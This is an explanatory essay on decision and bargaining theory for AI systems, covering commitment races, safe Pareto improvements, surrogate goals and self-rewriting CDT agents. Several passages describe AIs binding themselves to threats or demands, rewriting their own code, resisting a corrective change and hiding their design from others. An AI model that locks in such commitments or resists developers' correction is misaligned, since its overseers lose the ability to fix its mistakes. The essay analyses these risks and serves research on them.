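Two AI systems that could read each other's code and make binding promises would avoid many of the failures described so far. But they could still fail to agree, because they would have to choose which deal to make.

### Collective action and bargaining

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each needs only an assurance that the other will cooperate. This is a collective action problem, and programs that cooperate only with each other can solve it.

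In a bargaining problem, several outcomes are better for both sides than no deal, and the sides disagree about which to take. Suppose two AIs, Alice and Bob, are dividing 100 units of computing power that neither can use until they agree. Both would prefer either a 60–40 split or a 40–60 split to no deal. Each split is also Pareto-optimal, meaning no other outcome would make one side better off without making the other worse off.

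In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni argues that greater intelligence helps more with collective action problems, which come from nature, than with bargaining problems, which come from other agents. Better technology for making commitments tends to solve collective action problems, but in bargaining, agents may use the same technology to insist on their own preferred deal.

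Even in a prisoner's dilemma, players can face a bargaining problem if they share a random device. They could agree to both cooperate 60% of the time, and to have Alice defect while Bob cooperates the other 40%. Alice would average 1.4 and Bob 0.2, which is still better for both than mutual defection. Bob would prefer mutual cooperation every time, so they may disagree about which agreement to make.

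### Why agents risk a costly conflict

A fight destroys things, so afterwards both sides can usually name a deal that would have left them better off. DiGiovanni argues that even very intelligent agents might fight, because a strategy can be the best one given what an agent knows when it chooses and still turn out badly for everyone.

One reason is private information. Suppose Alice and Bob are contesting resources worth 100, and a fight would destroy 20. Alice knows whether she is strong, with a 70% chance of winning, or weak, with a 40% chance, but Bob does not. A strong Alice expects 0.7 × 80 = 56 from fighting and a weak one expects 32, so each accepts any offer at least that large. Bob can offer 56, which Alice will accept either way, or offer 32 and risk a fight in which he would expect 0.3 × 80 = 24. If s is his probability that she is strong:

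Offer 56: 44

Offer 32: (1 − s) × 68 + s × 24 = 68 − 44s

The low offer is better for Bob if s, his estimate of the chance that she is strong, is below about 55%. If his estimate is 30%, he makes the low offer, which gives him an expected payoff of 54.8 and a 30% risk of war.

DiGiovanni describes a "mock fight" deal in which Alice and Bob divide everything according to their chances of winning. If Alice is strong, she would get 70 and Bob would get 30, and both would do better than if they fought. But Alice would also claim to be strong if she were weak, and Bob may be unable to check. Bob's calculation is the same under CDT, EDT and FDT, provided that Alice's strength and reply don't depend on a forecast of his offer.

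Bargaining can also break down because an agent may commit to a demand before it knows what the other side will do. If it waits to see the other's demand, it loses the chance to influence that demand. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a 2026 plan from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, gives an example in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Each AI needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out.

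### Commitment races

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that AI systems could find it hard to avoid committing to incompatible demands. Agents who care only about future consequences give in to credible commitments, so each wants to bind itself to a large demand before the other does.

Each AI also has a reason to wait, because an agent that has thought for longer makes better commitments. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop and take the larger part of a pot or pass and let it grow. Both would end up richer if they kept passing, but each does best by stopping just before the other does. Likewise, both AIs would benefit if both thought for longer, but each gains by committing a little earlier. They may therefore commit before they know about each other and before they have thought the matter through.

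Bargaining can end badly even if neither AI is greedy. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs rewrite themselves to resist and heavily punish bullies. One defines a bully as anyone who demands more than the Nash bargaining solution, which is the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. When they meet years later, they end up in an all-out war.

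The two solutions can differ a great deal. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100 units of computing power, and Alice can use all of them but Bob can use only 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50, since that makes the product of their shares as large as possible. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them two thirds of the most they could use, which is about 67 units for Alice and 33 for Bob. If Alice has adopted Kalai–Smorodinsky and Bob has adopted Nash, she asks for 67 and he asks for 50, and each regards the other's demand as bullying. If they swapped solutions, Alice would ask for 50 and Bob for 33, leaving 17 units unused.

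Kokotajlo doesn't claim that disastrous commitments are the default outcome, and he isn't certain the problem is a big one. He considers the objection that an AI foolish enough to rush into a commitment would also fall for many other "do this now before it's too late" arguments, and so would be too incompetent to be dangerous. He hopes this is true but would not count on it.

A 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argues that a superintelligent AI (an "ASI") would not need to rush into commitments when bargaining. If Alice is bargaining with Bob, she loses her advantage only when she learns what he has committed to, so she can think for as long as she likes if she avoids finding out. The post's author later worried that she might work out Bob's commitment by accident while thinking about what kind of agent he is.

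This approach has a flaw that may be fatal. Alice could add an exception to her policy, under which she gives in to anyone who made a large demand without knowing about the exception. The exception cannot have encouraged agents who did not know about it, so adding it seems to do her no harm. But if many agents add the exception, those who blindly commit to large demands will do well, and the race to commit starts again.

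### Updateless agents in a game of Chicken

An updateless agent also seems to have no need to rush into commitments, because it can decide late and still follow the policy that a wiser version of its earlier self would have committed to. DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent some mistakes, such as an agent making a harsh commitment because it had not yet thought of a good compromise.

Updateless agents can still make incompatible demands. An updateless agent avoids basing its choices on information that would weaken its bargaining position, and the other side's demand is information of this kind. If both agents ignore each other's demands, they are like two drivers in a game of Chicken who must choose at the same moment.

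In the version of Chicken described earlier, with payoffs of 1, 0, −1 and −10, going straight is better if the other driver goes straight less than 10% of the time. Suppose Alice and Bob start with slightly different beliefs about each other:

| | Chance that the other goes straight | Value of swerving | Value of going straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 6% | −0.06 | 0.34 |
| Bob | 8% | −0.08 | 0.12 |

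Both go straight, and each loses 10, though neither miscalculated. If Alice had seen Bob throw out his steering wheel, she would have swerved under CDT and avoided the crash, but her updateless policy does not depend on that information.

Accurate beliefs would make crashes rarer but not eliminate them. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each driver goes straight 10% of the time, so they crash in 1% of games. If the payoff for a crash were -100 instead of -10, each would go straight only 1% of the time, and they would crash once in 10,000 games. An AI that does not mind conflict much is more dangerous. If its payoff for a crash is only -2, it will go straight unless it thinks the other driver is at least 50% likely to do the same.

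DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will usually avoid catastrophic conflict, since more agents accept fair demands than unfair ones. But he doubts that every AI will find the risk of conflict too great, because AIs could have values and beliefs very different from those of humans.

### Agents that reason differently

Two AIs that both follow FDT could still crash in a game of Chicken. An FDT agent swerves when it faces an exact copy of itself, but two AIs can follow the same theory and still run different decision procedures. DiGiovanni adds that agents may not converge on a single best procedure for bargaining, because how well a procedure works depends on which other agents the agent meets.

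Suppose two FDT agents learned to bargain in different populations. In the first agent's past, 90% of counterparts accepted 30 units out of 100, so demanding 70 earned an average of 63, which was better than asking for half. In the second agent's past, only 60% accepted 30 units, so demanding 70 earned an average of 42, and it learned to insist on half. When they meet, their demands add up to 120. If they know they learned different lessons, neither has much reason to think that lowering its own demand would lower the other's.

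A CDT agent and an FDT agent can also have trouble bargaining. If neither can observe or predict the other, both treat the other's demand as fixed, and the difference between their theories doesn't matter. But if the CDT agent can read the FDT agent's code before it chooses, it will accept any demand that leaves it better off than no deal. An FDT agent that knows this can demand 90 units out of 100 and get them. FDT recommends restraint only when the other side would refuse or is running the same procedure.

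The CDT agent might instead commit first to demanding 90. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* compares such an agent to a boulder in the road. An agent that follows a theory like FDT would swerve for a natural boulder, but not for an agent that had turned itself into one because it expected others to swerve. But the FDT agent may not know which of the two it faces.

Let k be the fraction of these demands that CDT agents would lock in even if FDT agents always refused them. An FDT agent that always accepts gets 10 each time. One that always refuses gets nothing when the CDT agent makes the demand anyway and 50 when it offers an even split instead, for an average of (1 − k) × 50. The FDT agent therefore refuses if k is below 80%. If k is 60%, refusing gets it 20 on average, but 60% of the encounters end with both sides getting nothing. CDT agents might keep locking in such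 demands because they mostly bargain with other CDT agents, who give in.

### Refusing unfair offers

Some people think agents could avoid commitment races by committing to a fair demand and refusing unfair ones more often the more unfair they are. DiGiovanni calls this the Fair Policy. Suppose Alice thinks an even split of 100 units is fair, and Bob demands more than 50. She can accept with a probability just low enough that, on average, he gains nothing by asking for more than half.

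| Bob's demand | Chance of acceptance at which he averages 50 | Alice's average | Average loss to both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 0 |
| 60 | 83% | 33 | 17 |
| 80 | 62.5% | 12.5 | 37.5 |

If Bob knows Alice's policy and she accepts slightly less often than this, his best demand is 50. Unlike a flat refusal, the policy also lets some deals go through when he has made a mistake.

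The policy works less well if Bob has to choose his demand before he knows whom he will meet. Suppose Alice accepts a demand for 80 only 56.25% of the time, so Bob averages 45 against her. Suppose also that a fraction f of the people he might meet behave like Alice, and the rest accept anything. Demanding 80 then earns him an average of f × 45 + (1 − f) × 80, which is more than 50 if f is below about 86%. He might reasonably commit to demanding 80 even though some of his deals will fail.

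Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, are bargaining. A commenter on the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda argued that smart agents would easily solve the problem, because it would be irrational to threaten an agent that follows a policy like Alice's. The reply was that Bob might have committed himself when he expected Alice to follow a different policy. DiGiovanni concludes that the Fair Policy solves bargaining only if nearly all capable agents adopt it, or if the other side chooses its demand in response to it. Bob may not respond that way, for the same reason that Alice does not choose her policy in response to his: she does not want to be exploited.

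The Fair Policy also requires agreement about what is fair. If Bob sincerely thinks his fair share is 67 units and Alice thinks it is 50, she will accept his demand at most 75% of the time, so at least a quarter of their deals will fail even though neither is trying to exploit the other.

### Counter-offers that cost both sides

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky proposed a way for agents to compromise without rewarding exaggerated claims. He says an agent should accept a deal it considers unfair only if both sides do worse than they would under the deal it considers fair.

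Suppose Alice thinks the fair outcome gives each side 100. If Bob refuses it, she offers 98 for herself and 99 for him, then 96 for herself and 98 for him. Bob makes a similar series of offers starting from his own idea of a fair deal, and they settle where the two series meet. Both end up with less than 100, so Bob cannot gain by claiming that fairness entitles him to more.

A commenter proposed a simple version in which each side gets the share that the other considers fair for it. In the computing example, Alice thinks the fair split is 67 for her and 33 for Bob, while Bob thinks it is 50 each. She gets 50 and he gets 33, so they waste 17 units instead of all 100. If she claimed 80, she would still get 50, and he would get only 20. Exaggerating neither helps nor hurts her in this version, but it is supposed to leave her slightly worse off under Yudkowsky's series of offers.

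DiGiovanni objects that one side may not want to use the method. In his example, an aligned AI called Friendly bargains with Clippy, an AI whose goals people would not want. Clippy expects Friendly to back down if there is a risk of war, and doesn't much mind fighting. It refuses to use the method because it thinks that agreeing would give Friendly less to fear, and Friendly would then demand more.

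Friendly could promise not to demand more than it would have if Clippy had refused to join. But to make that promise credible, it would have to show what it would have demanded in that case. DiGiovanni thinks this may be harder to verify than other kinds of commitment.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. The agents do not have to agree on what is fair. Oesterheld and Conitzer formalized the idea in 2022 for people who let representatives play a game for them.

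*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two games for Alice and Bob, Chicken and a trivial game that gives each of them $5. Which game is better for them depends on who would swerve in Chicken. Changing the game is safe only if one can tell that it helps them without predicting how they would play.

One safe change to Chicken would make crashes less harmful and leave everything else as it was. Suppose Alice and Bob each have an AI driver, and each owner loses 10 in a crash. They install a device that stops both cars if neither swerves and charges each owner 2, but they instruct the drivers to choose as if the owners would still lose 10. If each driver independently goes straight 20% of the time, neither swerves in 4% of games, and each owner's average loss per game from these cases falls from 0.4 to 0.08. Both owners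 gain as long as the drivers sometimes go straight in the same game.

The instruction to choose as before is essential. If the drivers responded to the reduced harm from conflict, each would go straight half the time in equilibrium. Each owner would then lose 0.5 on average, compared with 0.1 in the original game, so making conflict less harmful would have left both worse off.

The guarantee therefore depends on how the representatives behave. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) formally states one assumption about this. If two games differ only in the labels on their moves, the representatives must play them in corresponding ways. This assumption is reasonable for a program that looks only at payoffs, but the wording of the labels might influence a language model.

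Surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in 2017. In the earlier blackmail example, suppose Bob adopts the goal of protecting a worthless token and would pay as readily to save it as to save his money. If destroying the token costs Alice less than the $500 she would lose by pressing the button, she will threaten the token instead. She gets paid as often as before, and if Bob refuses to pay, he loses only the token.

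Agents can also agree to renegotiate after a clash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) describes programs that bargain as usual unless their demands conflict. If they do conflict and the other program also renegotiates, each proposes outcomes that are better for both, and they take one if their proposals match. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, under certain conditions this leaves no agent worse off than if it had given in completely. In the Chicken example, each driver would lose at most 1, even if both had committed to going straight.

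An agent might still refuse to take part for the same reason as Clippy. If Bob knows that conflict will do little damage, he may demand more at the start, much as people with insurance may take more risks. Alice will take part only if doing so does not lead Bob to demand more, and the agenda treats the exact condition as an open question. Oesterheld has also pointed out that an improvement on the original game may not be better than a player's other options, such as ordering its driver always to go straight.

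According to the agenda, advanced AIs would probably use safe Pareto improvements without any help, but people or AIs might rule them out by mistake. For example, a developer might prohibit an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. Surrogate goals may also fail if an agent adopts them after making other bargaining commitments.

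### Delaying commitments

Another proposal is to make commitments provisional at first. Agents would register them on a shared system that records the time of each one, such as a blockchain, and could withdraw them within a fixed period, say one minute. Each agent would submit its final decision in sealed form before the period ended, so that neither could use an early decision to pressure the other. Only the agent that registered later could make its decision depend on the other's.

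Suppose Alice commits to going straight, and Bob does the same a second later, before he has seen her commitment. He can submit the decision "withdraw if Alice does not", which lets him swerve if she keeps her commitment and go straight if she withdraws hers. Because she knows he can do this, she has little reason to withdraw. They avoid the crash, but she gets the better outcome only because she was a second faster. They might then use the remaining time to find a deal that both prefer.

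The delay helps only if agents cannot easily bind themselves in some other way. It does not help if Bob can throw out a real steering wheel or give his decision to a go-between Alice trusts. He might also refuse to withdraw because he wants a reputation for never backing down.

| Proposal | What happens when demands clash | What it assumes about the other party |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse in proportion to unfairness | Some deals fail at random | It responds to the policy, or follows the same policy with a similar idea of fairness |
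| Descending counter-offers | Both sides get less than they could have | It agrees to use the method, and trusts that this will not raise the other's demand |
| Safe Pareto improvement | A cheaper outcome replaces the conflict | It accepts the same change and still bargains as if conflict were costly |
| Delayed commitments | The later party can withdraw | It cannot make credible commitments outside the system |

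### Agents trained on different ideas of fairness

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) tested what happens when developers independently train agents on different ideas of fairness. The experiments predate current language-model agents and used small neural networks and lookup tables. In one game, two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2, and if their choices differ, neither gets anything.

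Three reasonable rules lead to three different outcomes. Maximising the total payoff selects B, with a total of 5 against 4. Maximising the payoff of the worse-off player selects S, which gives that player 2 instead of 1. Maximising the product of the payoffs leads to tossing a shared coin to choose between B and S, which gives the players average payoffs of 3 and 1.5 and a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either outcome alone. Stastny and colleagues call a clash between agents trained on different rules "normative disagreement".

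One study used two training methods. In the first, each agent accounted for how its opponent would learn. In the second, an agent learned to maximise a chosen measure of joint welfare and to punish opponents it judged to be cheating. The study tested both methods on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated B-or-S game, and two games in which agents collect coins on a grid. It then compared agents trained together to agents trained separately.

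Separately trained agents typically cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary coin game. In the B-or-S game and a coin game with unequal rewards, they did slightly worse than agents trained together when they shared an idea of fairness, and much worse when they didn't. In the unequal coin game, agents sometimes mistook an opponent's different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

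The researchers then gave each agent a set of acceptable rules instead of one. If the opponent seemed to be following a different rule, the agent picked again at random from its set before considering punishment. Coordination in the B-or-S game failed only when the two agents' sets had no rule in common. But an agent that accepted several rules ended up following the preferred rule of an opponent that accepted only one. In that game, a first player that accepted several rules could get 2 instead of 4.

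The agents also knew each other's rewards, which real negotiators often do not. Stastny and colleagues varied the training method and the idea of fairness, and their results support the claim that separately built systems can fail to agree even when each is willing to cooperate. They did not compare CDT, EDT and FDT, so we cannot infer from their results which decision theory would fail less often.

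### Evidence from language models

The more recent experiments with language models do not answer this question either. Shi and colleagues' games and the Diplomacy study compared how different models keep promises, but neither varied the decision procedure while keeping the model the same. However, the disagreement about whether announcements were binding in Shi and colleagues' mixed groups resembles the mismatch that Stastny and colleagues created deliberately.

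Researchers are starting to study the reasoning behind such failures. The Center on Long-Term Risk writes in its agenda that, in its informal experience, current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes plans to test whether models endorse commitments that would rule out such improvements. The Center cautions in its agenda that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and that results from current models may not apply to later ones.

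## How an AI might change its own decision procedure

A CDT agent that binds itself early enough can avoid many of the losses described so far. People bind themselves with contracts and witnesses, but an AI that can edit its own code, or write the code of its replacement, could instead change how it makes choices. It would have to judge each change by the theory it already follows. This weakens some people's argument that a flawed decision theory would be a temporary problem because a capable AI would notice the flaw and fix it.

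### Why a CDT agent would rewrite itself

Suppose a CDT agent learns at 10:00 that a predictor will scan its code at 11:00, fill the boxes in Newcomb's problem according to what she finds, and offer them to the agent at noon. She is right 99% of the time. Rewriting the code before the scan can affect her forecast, so CDT counts the forecast among the effects of a rewrite. If the agent leaves its code alone, it will take both boxes and can expect $11,000. If it installs a rule to take one box, it can expect $990,000, so it would pay up to $979,000 to install the rule.

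In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky calls a theory reflectively inconsistent if an agent that follows it would choose to replace it. But a CDT agent would not rewrite itself into an EDT agent. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering it the chance to make two binding promises, one to take a single box in Newcomb's problem and one not to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. It would accept the first if the predictor had not yet examined it, but it would reject the second even if the cancer had not yet developed, because the kind of agent it is has no effect on the lesion.

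Rewriting also works better than hiring someone to enforce a promise, because an agent that has rewritten itself no longer wants to undo the arrangement. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes a CDT agent who pays an assistant $100 to stand by and threaten to shoot her if she takes the transparent box. If someone later unexpectedly offers to send the assistant away for another $100, she accepts. If the predictor foresaw this, she finds the opaque box empty and leaves with $800, which is $200 less than if she had made no preparations.

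### What Son-of-CDT keeps and what it ignores

Now suppose the predictor scanned the agent at 9:00. When the agent rewrites its code at 10:00, it cannot change what she saw, so it calculates that the opaque box is equally likely to be full whichever rule it adopts. A rule to take both boxes is therefore worth $1,000 more. The agent installs code that takes one box against a predictor who scans it at 11:00, and both boxes against one who scanned it at 9:00. This procedure is called Son-of-CDT. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the moment when the old agent wrote the code as having "magical significance" for the new one.

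When the predictor makes her forecast matters less than where she got her information. She could wait until noon and still use the 9:00 scan, by predicting that the agent will rewrite itself at 10:00 and what the new code will do. The new agent takes both boxes in that case too, and the predictor usually foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty.

A small chance of a new scan is enough to change the new agent's choice. Let w be the chance that the predictor scans again after 10:00 and relies on what she finds. If she does, taking one box raises the chance of a full box from 1% to 99%, so when the agent plans at 10:00, this adds w × $980,000 to the expected value of taking one box. Taking one box costs $1,000, so the new agent does it if w is above about 0.1%.

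*Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, describes an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) and will play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. The agent can rewrite itself before it is copied, and again between the copying and the game. It uses the first chance to make itself cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change. If it misses that chance, it declines the second, because its own rewrite would not cause the copy to make the same change.

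Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a CDT agent rewriting itself at time t will adopt the rule of always doing what causal reasoning at time t would have recommended. An agent's choices depend on both its preferences and its method of working out what would happen if it acted differently. Under CDT, the results of that method change as events move from the future into the past. The rewrite prevents further changes, but it does not recover anything the agent had already lost.

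Son-of-CDT therefore takes account of predictions caused by its own later code, but ignores other predictions. Suppose two companies install the same CDT system, and each copy then rewrites itself. Neither rewrite causes the other, so the two new agents defect in a one-time prisoner's dilemma if they cannot read each other's code. If they can, they can cooperate conditionally. Son-of-CDT also ignores distant agents that reason as it does but that it can never affect.

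A CDT agent would install FDT if every predictor examined the new agent afresh, because FDT earns more from predictors. But if some predictors will keep using scans made before the change, the CDT agent calculates that an FDT successor would give up $1,000 each time it met one of them.

### Someone who has the old code

An AI can lose a lot of money by ignoring old scans, as in Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail case. A researcher has an AI's original source code and a virus. If he releases the virus, he and the AI will each lose $150 million unless the AI pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. After he gets the code, but before he decides whether to release the virus, the AI can rewrite itself.

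If the AI would use this opportunity to bind itself to refuse, the researcher can work that out from its code and will leave it alone. But a CDT agent reasons that the researcher's decision depends on what his simulation of it does, which its own rewrite cannot affect. If the simulation binds itself, no virus will come whatever the real AI does. If the simulation does not, the virus will come, and a real AI that has bound itself to refuse will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. The agent therefore sees a possible cost in the rewrite and no benefit. If it were sure the simulation would not bind itself, it would pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

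Refusing can be the better policy even if the researcher's predictions are imperfect. If he is equally accurate about payers and refusers, and releases the virus whenever he expects payment, he only has to be right more than 60% of the time. He has less leverage over the AI if its choices come to depend on things it has learned since he obtained the code, because he cannot include them in his simulation.

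### Whether EDT and FDT agents would rewrite themselves

An EDT agent already takes one box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, so it has no reason to change its decision procedure for that case. But it would change its procedure before a termite letter arrived, so that it would refuse to pay. Once it has the letter, changing its procedure to refuse would be as much evidence of termites as refusing, so it keeps its code and pays.

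Yudkowsky describes another case, Newcomb's Soda. A trial gives half its participants, chosen at random, a soda that creates an unnoticeable desire for chocolate ice cream, and everyone who drank it later receives $1,000,000. The other half get a soda that creates a desire for vanilla, and no prize. Participants then choose an ice cream, and anyone who eats vanilla gets $1,000. Of those who chose chocolate, 90% had drunk the chocolate soda, and of those who chose vanilla, 90% had drunk the vanilla soda. An EDT agent chooses chocolate, which it values at $900,000, over vanilla, which it values at $101,000. Before the trial, however, the same agent would bind itself to choosing vanilla if it could. At that point a rule of always choosing vanilla is worth $501,000 and a rule of always choosing chocolate is worth $500,000, because adopting either rule gives the agent no evidence about which soda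 it will be given.

Unlike a CDT agent, an EDT agent that rewrites itself at 10:00 installs one-boxing even against scans made before the rewrite, because its decision to do so is evidence about what the predictor saw at 9:00. The decision is not evidence if the agent already knows the forecast, or knows its old code so well that it learns nothing new from the rewrite. The table compares the results of a 10:00 rewrite, assuming neither condition holds unless a row says that the agent has seen something.

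| Situation | CDT agent's successor | EDT agent's successor | FDT agent, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, scan at 11:00 | one box | one box | one box |
| Newcomb's problem, scan at 9:00 | both boxes | one box | one box |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a copy made at 9:00 | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Transparent boxes, seen full at 9:50 | both boxes | both boxes | one box |
| Termite letter, received at 9:50 | refuse | pay | refuse |
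| Blackmail at noon by someone with the 9:00 code | pay | refuse | refuse |

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that an FDT agent needs no binding commitments, because it can adopt the best disposition when the occasion arises. Arbital makes the same claim about logical decision theories, the family that includes FDT, and adds that agents that follow these theories prefer to stay as they are.

The claim that functional decision theory (FDT) is stable, meaning that an agent following it would not choose to replace it, holds only in some environments. If a predictor rewarded agents for following alphabetical decision theory, which picks whichever option comes first alphabetically, any agent would have a reason to adopt it, including one that follows FDT. Because of cases like this, Yudkowsky limits his claims to fair problems, where outcomes depend on an agent's decisions and not on the algorithm that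 produces them. An FDT agent might also replace itself with a simpler program if other people could not tell that it followed FDT but could read and trust ten lines of code. FDT's stability is also inferred from worked examples rather than proved.

### How a rewrite can do harm

A CDT agent has a reason to rewrite itself quickly, because it will permanently ignore any scan made before the rewrite. Commitment races involve a similar pressure. But an agent that rewrites itself early does so with less information. In the earlier example of Alice and Bob, giving in to a threat cost $1,000 and refusing cost $10,000. Suppose an AI in Bob's position believes that refusers receive 5% as many threats as payers, and binds itself to refuse. If it is right, it saves an average of $500 for each threat a payer would have received. If the true figure is 20%, it loses an extra $1,000 instead. Binding itself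 is worthwhile only if it is more than two thirds sure of the lower figure, and an AI in a hurry may not check whether it has enough evidence to be that sure.

The AI could add an exception for new evidence, but threateners would then try to supply that evidence. Son-of-CDT is less rigid than a promise to perform a particular act, because it can respond to facts it learns later. But it still compares plans using the probabilities it had when it rewrote itself, even if some were badly wrong.

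A rewrite can also pass a flaw on to later systems. According to Arbital, every agent that Son-of-CDT builds will attach the same importance to the moment when the first CDT agent wrote Son-of-CDT's code. Suppose the AI designs a new system a year later for a company that runs a million copies. It judges the design as of 10:00 on the day of the rewrite, when taking earlier scans into account seemed to bring no benefit. All million copies would therefore give in to a blackmailer who could use the original code to predict them.

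Developers who notice the mistake may find it hard to correct. The AI in Retro Blackmail would pay to avoid the change that would protect it. Even a well-chosen commitment to refuse payment creates a problem for developers. If they can switch it off, a blackmailer can pressure them to do so, but if they can't, they have no way to remove it when it turns out to be a mistake.

People can make the same kind of error on an AI's behalf. In comments under *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni worries that developers will make bad decisions about commitments and lock those decisions into early systems. His example is training an AI to follow the Fair Policy, with no other safeguard. He suggests that developers at least instruct their AIs to be cautious about difficult decision theory problems that the AIs may have to face without consulting anyone.

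### Whether a capable AI would repair the flaw

In the 2014 post *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, Soares wrote that any sufficiently powerful intelligence built to use CDT would soon modify itself to stop using it. This is right if the AI can change itself and has some reason to expect predictors. It would not have to foresee each encounter, because a single rule, to follow whatever policy would have looked best at 10:00, also covers hitchhikers and blackmailers it has never thought about.

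Soares and Fallenstein accept that rewriting would remove much of the bad behaviour of CDT and EDT agents, but deny that it would lead to a satisfactory procedure. An AI changes its procedure to avoid what it counts as losses, and a CDT agent does not count the missing million as a loss if the predictor scanned it an hour ago. It sees a choice between taking an extra $1,000 and leaving it. More intelligence would help the agent calculate more accurately but would not change what it tries to maximise.

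Yudkowsky has made a similar point in online discussions. He compares decision theories to goals and says that they have several stable end points, and that CDT leads to Son-of-CDT, not FDT. If he is right, developers who want an AI to end up with FDT cannot rely on self-improvement. More evidence may not resolve the difference, as it can with people's beliefs, because a Son-of-CDT agent and an FDT agent could agree on every fact, including how much money each kind of agent makes against old scans, and still disagree about whether to take one box.

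Yudkowsky's main objection to Son-of-CDT concerns bargaining. An FDT agent that can predict a CDT agent can demand nearly everything, say $9.99 out of $10, and get it. Yudkowsky argues that the CDT agent could not escape this by building a successor, because it would assume that the successor's design could not affect the FDT agent's demand, and so would build one that also accepted a cent.

The argument has weak points. The FDT agent has to know that the successor descends from a CDT agent, and the successor has every reason to hide this. It also has to decide which systems count as descendants, which is difficult if programmers who reason causally helped build most AIs. If the FDT agent decides how to respond only after reading the successor's code, the CDT agent can gain by building a successor that refuses to accept less than half. Yudkowsky answers that CDT agents would tend to build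 one particular algorithm, which others could recognise. That is plausible for an idealised agent, but less so for a language model whose weights nobody can interpret.

Defenders of Son-of-CDT can also point out that an AI could rewrite itself on its first day, when few outsiders had examined it. The predictions it mishandled would then come mainly from its developers, people who had stolen its code, and similar systems built elsewhere. This group is small if a company guards the system carefully, but large if the code is public from the start. The case for Son-of-CDT therefore depends on security and timing as well as decision theory, and so does the stronger claim that a CDT superintelligence with good goals would do well enough.

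### Whether competition favours one decision theory

Even if no AI repaired itself, competition might remove the flaw. If agents that take one box in Newcomb's problem become richer, they might outlast or buy out agents that take two. DiGiovanni finds one-boxing intuitive, but says he came reluctantly to the view that competition does not clearly favour it.

DiGiovanni argues that a CDT agent can commit in advance to whatever behaviour benefits it. Soares had claimed that agents who follow logical decision theories would earn more by cooperating without any prior arrangement. In his example, a market will offer one of two trades with equal probability. Either Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, or the reverse, and they cannot trade with each other. If both accept whichever trade comes, each gains $499,999.50 on average. DiGiovanni replies that CDT agents could commit to accepting before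 they knew which trade was coming, and he says the same about other unforeseen deals.

A commenter objected that a CDT agent who makes all these commitments has become an FDT agent in practice, so FDT has won. DiGiovanni replies that competition favours agents whom others treat better after observing them. It does not favour agents who accept a loss that would have been worthwhile if someone had observed them, when nobody did. He mentions counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, she gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid her $100 on tails, and on tails she asks for the $100. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, so a CDT agent would commit to it if it could. If the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails, paying only makes it $100 poorer.

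Whether competition would put an agent that pays at a disadvantage depends on how many coins are tossed. If the predictor tosses a separate coin for each of a thousand agents, those who would pay end up with far more money as a group than those who would not. If one coin decides for everybody and lands tails, every agent who pays falls behind. DiGiovanni's argument is strong for one-off games that cost an agent money and have no winners elsewhere, but weaker when many similar agents face the same kind of predictor independently.

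His argument also leaves out predictors that use old information, since a CDT agent's commitments do not cover them. If a 99% accurate predictor scans every agent at 9:00, FDT agents average $990,000, while CDT agents that rewrite themselves at 10:00 average $11,000. Competition would favour FDT if such predictors were common, but a CDT agent that prepared properly would earn as much as an FDT agent if predictors examined its current version. Competition also acts on the process that produces the agents, and some kinds of training push models towards CDT.

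Selection could also work through intelligence itself, if better reasoners tended to endorse one-boxing. DiGiovanni argues that no neutral measure ranks one-boxing above two-boxing, because the measures that favor it already assume that non-causal dependence counts. An AI could therefore become a much better reasoner and still keep its original view of Newcomb's problem.

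## What current AI models say and do in these problems

If DiGiovanni is right, an AI could keep getting better at reasoning without changing its answer to Newcomb's problem. Researchers can partly check this by putting the same questions to weaker and stronger language models. They can ask which decision theory a model endorses, and describe a puzzle and see what the model chooses. It is much harder to find out how a model behaves in deployment, when nobody has told it that the other party is a copy or a predictor.

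### Knowing the theories

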